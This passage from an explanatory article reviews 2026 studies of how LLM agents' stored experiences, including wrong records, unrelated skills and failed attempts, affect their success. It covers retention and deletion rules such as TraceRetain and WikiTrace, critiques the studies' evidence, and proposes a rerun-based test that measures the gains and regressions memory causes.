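| Nothing | 16.9 (100) | 40.5 (180) | 60.3 (100) |
| Everything | 13.0 (2,411) | 32.5 (2,125) | 60.0 (1,300) |
| Judged successful by a model | 31.4 (1,881) | 37.0 (1,161) | 60.7 (1,083) |
| Matches the known answer | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |

The first two agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. The strict filter worked best for all three, although its lead on network attacks is small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

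A filter can improve an agent's performance even when it accepts many wrong cases. EHRAgent's judge accepted about 1,780 new cases, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58 percent of the accepted cases were wrong. The agent still did almost twice as well as it did with the fixed store. AgentDriver did slightly worse with the cases its judge accepted than with its fixed store, which contained only correct paths.

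Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. The more a new task resembled the retrieved cases, the more the agent's output resembled the stored outputs. The paper plots this link as running averages but gives no correlation coefficient.

The plots alone are weak evidence of copying. Similar tasks tend to have similar correct answers, so even an agent that ignored its memory would show some of the same link. The appendix also describes AgentDriver's output similarity as a comparison with the correct path. If that description is right, its plot measures accuracy rather than copying. EHRAgent's measure is more convincing because it uses a plagiarism detector to compare the new code with the retrieved code.

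### How errors spread through the store

A better test of copying changes only the stored outputs. For each AgentDriver task, Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved case but replaced the agent's stored path with the correct one. Performance improved immediately, so the agent was using the stored paths. The benefit of the corrected paths grew over time when the agent saved everything or relied on the model's judgement. With the strict filter, performance using the agent's own records gradually caught up, and was slightly better than with the corrected ones after about 2,000 tasks.

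In another run, the researchers added random errors to the starting cases and let the agent save nothing new. Performance fell quickly within 500 tasks.

A simple model shows how saved errors feed on themselves. Let q be the share of stored records that are correct. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability a after retrieving a correct record and b after retrieving a wrong one. Its success rate is then

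s = q · a + (1 − q) · b

If the agent saves every attempt, new records are correct with probability s, so q moves towards the point where q = s:

q = b / (1 − a + b)

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the success rate settles at 0.33. Saving only the successes keeps it at 0.6, and a judge that accepts every success and half of the failures gives 0.45. The model assumes that every stored record is equally likely to be retrieved, but real searches retrieve some records more often than others. It still explains why a filter keeps helping, since each wrong record it rejects would have produced more wrong records later.

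### Deleting records by usefulness

A correct record can still be a bad example, like Ruth's voucher booking. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. A filter applied when the record is saved can't catch it because the booking did succeed, so the agent discovers the problem only by using the record.

They tested two ways of deleting such records. Deletion by use removes a record that the agent has seldom or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. Deletion by usefulness removes a record that the agent has retrieved at least five times if the average result of the tasks it was retrieved for is below a threshold. The table gives results with the strict filter, in the same format as before.

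| Deletion rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 (1,012) | 50.9 (1,178) | 63.3 (860) |
| By use | 39.0 (302) | 50.9 (467) | 61.8 (148) |
| By usefulness | 42.7 (784) | 51.8 (846) | 67.7 (755) |
| Both | 42.9 (248) | 49.8 (323) | 63.5 (82) |

Deleting records by use removed 60 to 83 percent of them with almost no loss in performance. Deleting them by usefulness raised success by up to 4.3 points. The paper's formula for the combined rule deletes a record only if it fails both checks, but the combined stores are smaller than those left by either rule alone, so the program must have deleted records that failed either check. Anyone who copies the formula would get a different result.

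These gains depend on knowing which tasks succeeded. When the language model judged success, deleting records by usefulness lowered CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent and AgentDriver's from 37.0 to 34.0 percent. The strict rule compares each answer with a known solution, which an agent in real use doesn't have. The agent may have partial evidence instead, such as a booking confirmation, a passing software test or a user undoing the action. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Xiong and colleagues point out that evaluations of later tasks also label the records the agent used, so those records need no separate labeling.

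Those labels are noisy. EHRAgent retrieves four cases at a time and labels all four by the same result. A record that comes up mainly for hard tasks will also look useless even if it helps. Good records can also fail by chance. EHRAgent's threshold with the strict filter was 0.7, so a record that leads to success 80 percent of the time has a 26 percent chance of failing the check at its fifth retrieval. Waiting for more retrievals would reduce such mistakes.

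Deletion by use has a different weakness, which is that it can delete records that are important but rarely needed. If Ruth's agent files her tax return once a year, a rule that looks only at the last few months would delete its record of how to file it. Xiong and colleagues didn't test rare but important tasks. They did reorder the tasks into three groups so that the kind of work changed abruptly, and the agents using both rules performed about as well as without the reordering.

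### Unrelated skills in the store

An agent that has worked for months will have many skills that don't apply to the current task. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of how such skills affect an agent. In the clean condition, the agent starts each sequence of tasks with an empty memory. In the noisy condition, it starts with 20 randomly chosen skills from unrelated situations.

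The paper defines both conditions but reports no separate results for the noisy one, so it doesn't show how much 20 unrelated skills hurt. The closest results come from sequences in which an agent does a task, then three unrelated tasks, then the first task again or a variant of it, perhaps with a different website or file name. The measure is the change in tokens used, since an agent that has learned a procedure should need fewer the second time.

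| Agent | Median change, same task | Median change, similar task |
|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | −35.2% | −29.2% |
| OpenClaw | −13.1% | +22.2% |

On the variant, GenericAgent kept most of its token savings, while OpenClaw used more tokens than on its first attempt. Jiang and colleagues suggest that OpenClaw had memorised particular answers, which stop working when the details change.

The sequences don't isolate the effect of the unrelated tasks. That would require running the same two attempts with nothing between them, scoring them the same way, and measuring how much work each variant takes without memory. Some variants may take more work, although GenericAgent's savings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The paper also gives scores for stability after interference, but these match the change between the second and third repeats of a task in a different sequence, which has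 no unrelated tasks. The comparison covers only 12 easy tasks, and several of the benchmark's authors also developed GenericAgent.

Token use is still worth recording, because success rates don't always show what an agent has learned. In the sequences without interruptions, GenericAgent completed 95.0 percent of tasks and OpenClaw 96.7 percent. But by the third repeat, GenericAgent used about 64,000 tokens per task and OpenClaw about 1.1 million.

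### Failed attempts at the same task

Failed attempts at the right task are harder to keep out of search results than unrelated skills. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) had an agent running on GPT-5-mini do 100 ALFWorld tasks and save a record of each. After every real record, Reddy added three invented failures with the same task description, so 75 percent of the store was noise.

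Reddy compared an unlimited store with stores of 50 records that used different rules for what to discard. The rule called TraceRetain gives each record a score:

score = w₁ · feature₁ + w₂ · feature₂ + …

TraceRetain scores each record using features that include whether the attempt succeeded, its age, how often the agent has retrieved it, how specific it is, how much it repeats other records and how well later tasks went after the agent used it. When the store is full, TraceRetain deletes the record with the lowest score. One version uses weights set by hand, while the other, TraceRetain-CEM, tries many sets of weights on 20 tasks and repeatedly refines the best ones.

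In the table, similarity is the average similarity between the task and the retrieved records. Precision@5 is the share of the top five retrieved records that are successful attempts at the same task or a closely related one.

| Store | Records kept | Similarity | Precision@5 | Tasks solved (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceRetain-CEM | 50 | 0.82 | 16.6% | 97 (92–99) |
| Unlimited | 400 | 0.87 | 12.4% | 95 (89–98) |
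| Newest records only | 50 | 0.81 | 3.8% | 94 (88–97) |
| No memory | 0 | – | 0.0% | 88 (80–93) |

The unlimited store returned records that were more similar to the current task but less useful than those from TraceRetain. The search compares task descriptions, and the invented failures have the same description as the real attempt. If the closest match is a task the agent once solved, the successful record ties for first place with three invented failures. TraceRetain discards most of the failures, so the search fills its five places with successful attempts at slightly different tasks, which lowers the similarity and raises the precision.

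Keeping only the newest records worked badly for the search. Each task adds four records, so a memory with room for 50 covers only the last 12 or 13 tasks, and few of those resemble the current one.

The differences in tasks solved are much less clear. The intervals for all the memories overlap, and TraceRetain-CEM solved only two more tasks than the unlimited store. Compared with no memory, TraceRetain-CEM gained ten tasks and lost one, a significant improvement (p = 0.012), while the unlimited store's improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.065). This difference in significance doesn't establish that one memory is better than the other. Even the store with 3.8 percent precision solved 94 tasks, so GPT-5-mini could evidently cope with poor examples. In a separate test on 50 new tasks without added noise, the unlimited store had the highest precision but solved the fewest tasks of any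 memory shown, 47 compared with 48 or 49 for the others.

Reddy warns that the invented noise favours TraceRetain, that the noisy test ran only once, and that the tuning tasks overlapped with the test tasks. Every invented record is also labelled a failure, and success is one of TraceRetain's features. A rule that ignored failed attempts would remove all the added noise, but the comparison doesn't include such a rule. Without added noise, discarding records by score had no clear advantage over keeping the newest. Over 200 ordinary tasks, the unlimited store and TraceRetain-CEM both solved 192, and a store of the newest 50 records solved 190.

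### Lessons that break tasks the agent could already do

In these studies, an average success rate can stay the same while memory fixes some tasks and breaks others. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, count the two separately. They run each task three times without memory and take the majority result as the usual one. Then

Gain = P(success with memory, given that the agent usually fails without it)

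Regression = P(failure with memory, given that the agent usually succeeds without it)

The table shows the results of applying this to everyday app tasks in AppWorld. The counts are averages over three trials. Without memory, the agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 158 of 210 tasks. The last two rows use the same lessons, but WikiTrace, the paper's own system, also links each lesson to the attempt it came from.

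| Memory | Newly solved | Newly failed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL (list of rules) | 21.0 | 20.3 | +0.7 |
| ReasoningBank (strategies) | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.7 |
| AWM (workflows) | 17.0 | 14.3 | +2.7 |
| Lessons alone | 25.3 | 14.0 | +11.3 |
| WikiTrace | 29.0 | 12.7 | +16.3 |

With ExpeL, the success rate rises only from 75.2 to 75.6 percent, but the result changes on about 41 tasks. The agent fails 20 tasks that it completed without memory, which matters to anyone who relies on it for one of them.

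Some of these changes happen by chance, because an agent doesn't get the same result every time. An agent that solves a task 80 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance of succeeding in at least two of three runs, but its next run will still fail one time in five. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every task three more times without memory. In these reruns, the agent failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it usually solved, averaged over eight sets of tasks.

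Regression was 6.5 percent with lessons alone and 4.5 percent with WikiTrace, compared with 9.7 percent for reruns, so these memories prevented more failures than they caused. The links to earlier attempts made the agent more reliable, but the remaining 4.5 percent does not measure how often memory did harm.

The researchers took 355 cases in which the agent solved a task in all three runs without memory but failed it with one of the five memories. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare the runs and look for the cause of each failure.

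| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The stored item was wrong | 70 |
| The item was sound but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent misread or misused a sound item | 45 |
| The agent followed a sound item but missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory found | 171 |

The first four causes account for 184 cases, or 52 percent. This share is approximate because it comes from one model's reading of the agents' reasoning, and that reasoning may leave out what actually influenced the agents.

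One of the wrong items concerned an ALFWorld task in which the agent has to look at an object under a lamp. ExpeL had saved the rule that the task is complete once the object is next to the lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and declared the task done, but it failed because it also has to be holding the object. One record that the rule was based on shows a lit lamp beside a pencil for several steps, and the task ends only when the agent picks up the pencil. In an AppWorld case, the agent followed a sound lesson, which was to answer a friend's request by text. The friend had asked only for an Amazon order and a request for money on Venmo, and the agent failed because it also sent a text.

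Agents can also ignore good lessons. Lee and colleagues cite this as a finding of *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026). The paper shuffles, corrupts or replaces the experience an agent retrieves and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes.

WikiTrace lets the agent check a lesson before relying on it. For each past attempt, a model writes up to three lessons and a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed. Every lesson links to the summary and the original record. The agent sees all the lessons at the start of a task and is told to open the record if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt. WikiTrace never revises a lesson, which avoids the decline that repeated rewriting can cause.

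The average score over the eight sets was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace, which cost 17 percent more per task than lessons alone. Among the 355 failures, wrong or inapplicable items caused 26 with lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace.

The paper attributes the improvement to access to the original records, but WikiTrace's prompt also includes instructions on when to doubt a lesson, which the lessons-only version leaves out. In three of the benchmarks, WikiTrace runs that never opened a record still scored 0.6 to 12.4 points above the lessons-only version, and the agent reported using fewer lessons. Some of the benefit may come from a more cautious prompt, which is easy to try. WikiTrace also puts every lesson in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether a search could find the right ones in a large store.

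On two benchmarks, lessons from failed attempts alone gave higher scores than lessons from successes alone, and using both gave the highest scores. However, lessons from failures alone produced the most regressions when the agent couldn't check them. These results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues, whose agents used failures as examples to copy rather than as warnings. A store that keeps failures should label them clearly and never present them as procedures.

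### A test with reruns to measure chance

The noise-injection procedure for conversations also works here, with two changes. The tester has to compare results task by task and run the agent without memory enough times to know how much its results vary.

1. Collect about 200 tasks with a reliable check of success, such as a test that inspects the finished booking. Build the store from other tasks, then freeze it so that one test run can't affect the next.
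2. Run each task three times without memory and record the majority result.
3. Run each task three more times without memory. Count how often these reruns fail a task the agent usually solves, and how often they solve one it usually fails. These are the chance rates.
4. Run each task three times with memory, keeping the model, the tools and the step limit the same. Calculate gain and regression, then subtract the chance rates.
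5. Repeat step 4 with noise in the store. Test unrelated skills first, then failed attempts at the same tasks, then successful attempts at tasks that look similar but need different steps. Ruth's voucher booking belongs in the last group, which is probably the hardest because no success label gives it away.
6. Look at the tasks that the agent solved in every run without memory and failed with it. Find the first action that differs, and check whether a retrieved item recommends it. Remove that item and run the task several more times. If the agent succeeds again, this is stronger evidence than a model's opinion of the cause.
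7. Replace the retrieved items with irrelevant ones of the same length. If the gain remains, it came from something other than what the agent remembered.

Suppose there are 200 tasks, of which the agent usually solves 150 and usually fails 50 without memory. On average, a rerun without memory fails 12 of the 150 and solves 10 of the 50, for a total of 148 solved. With memory, the agent fails 24 of the 150 and solves 26 of the 50, for a total of 152. The average success rate rises by only two points, from 74 to 76 percent. Compared with the rerun, the agent with memory solves 16 more of the tasks it usually fails (32 percent of them) and fails 12 more of the tasks it usually solves (8 percent).

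With 150 usually solved tasks and three runs of each, a regression rate near 10 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of 3 to 5 points, depending on how much results vary between runs of the same task. This is precise enough to detect serious harm, but not a difference as small as that between 6.5 and 4.5 percent. Lee and colleagues had about 650 such tasks. A builder with fewer should report the counts and avoid ranking memories with similar regression rates.

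The test needs repeating whenever the agent gets a new model. A stronger model solves more tasks without memory, so the same stored memories can correct fewer failures, and there are more successes that they could turn into failures.
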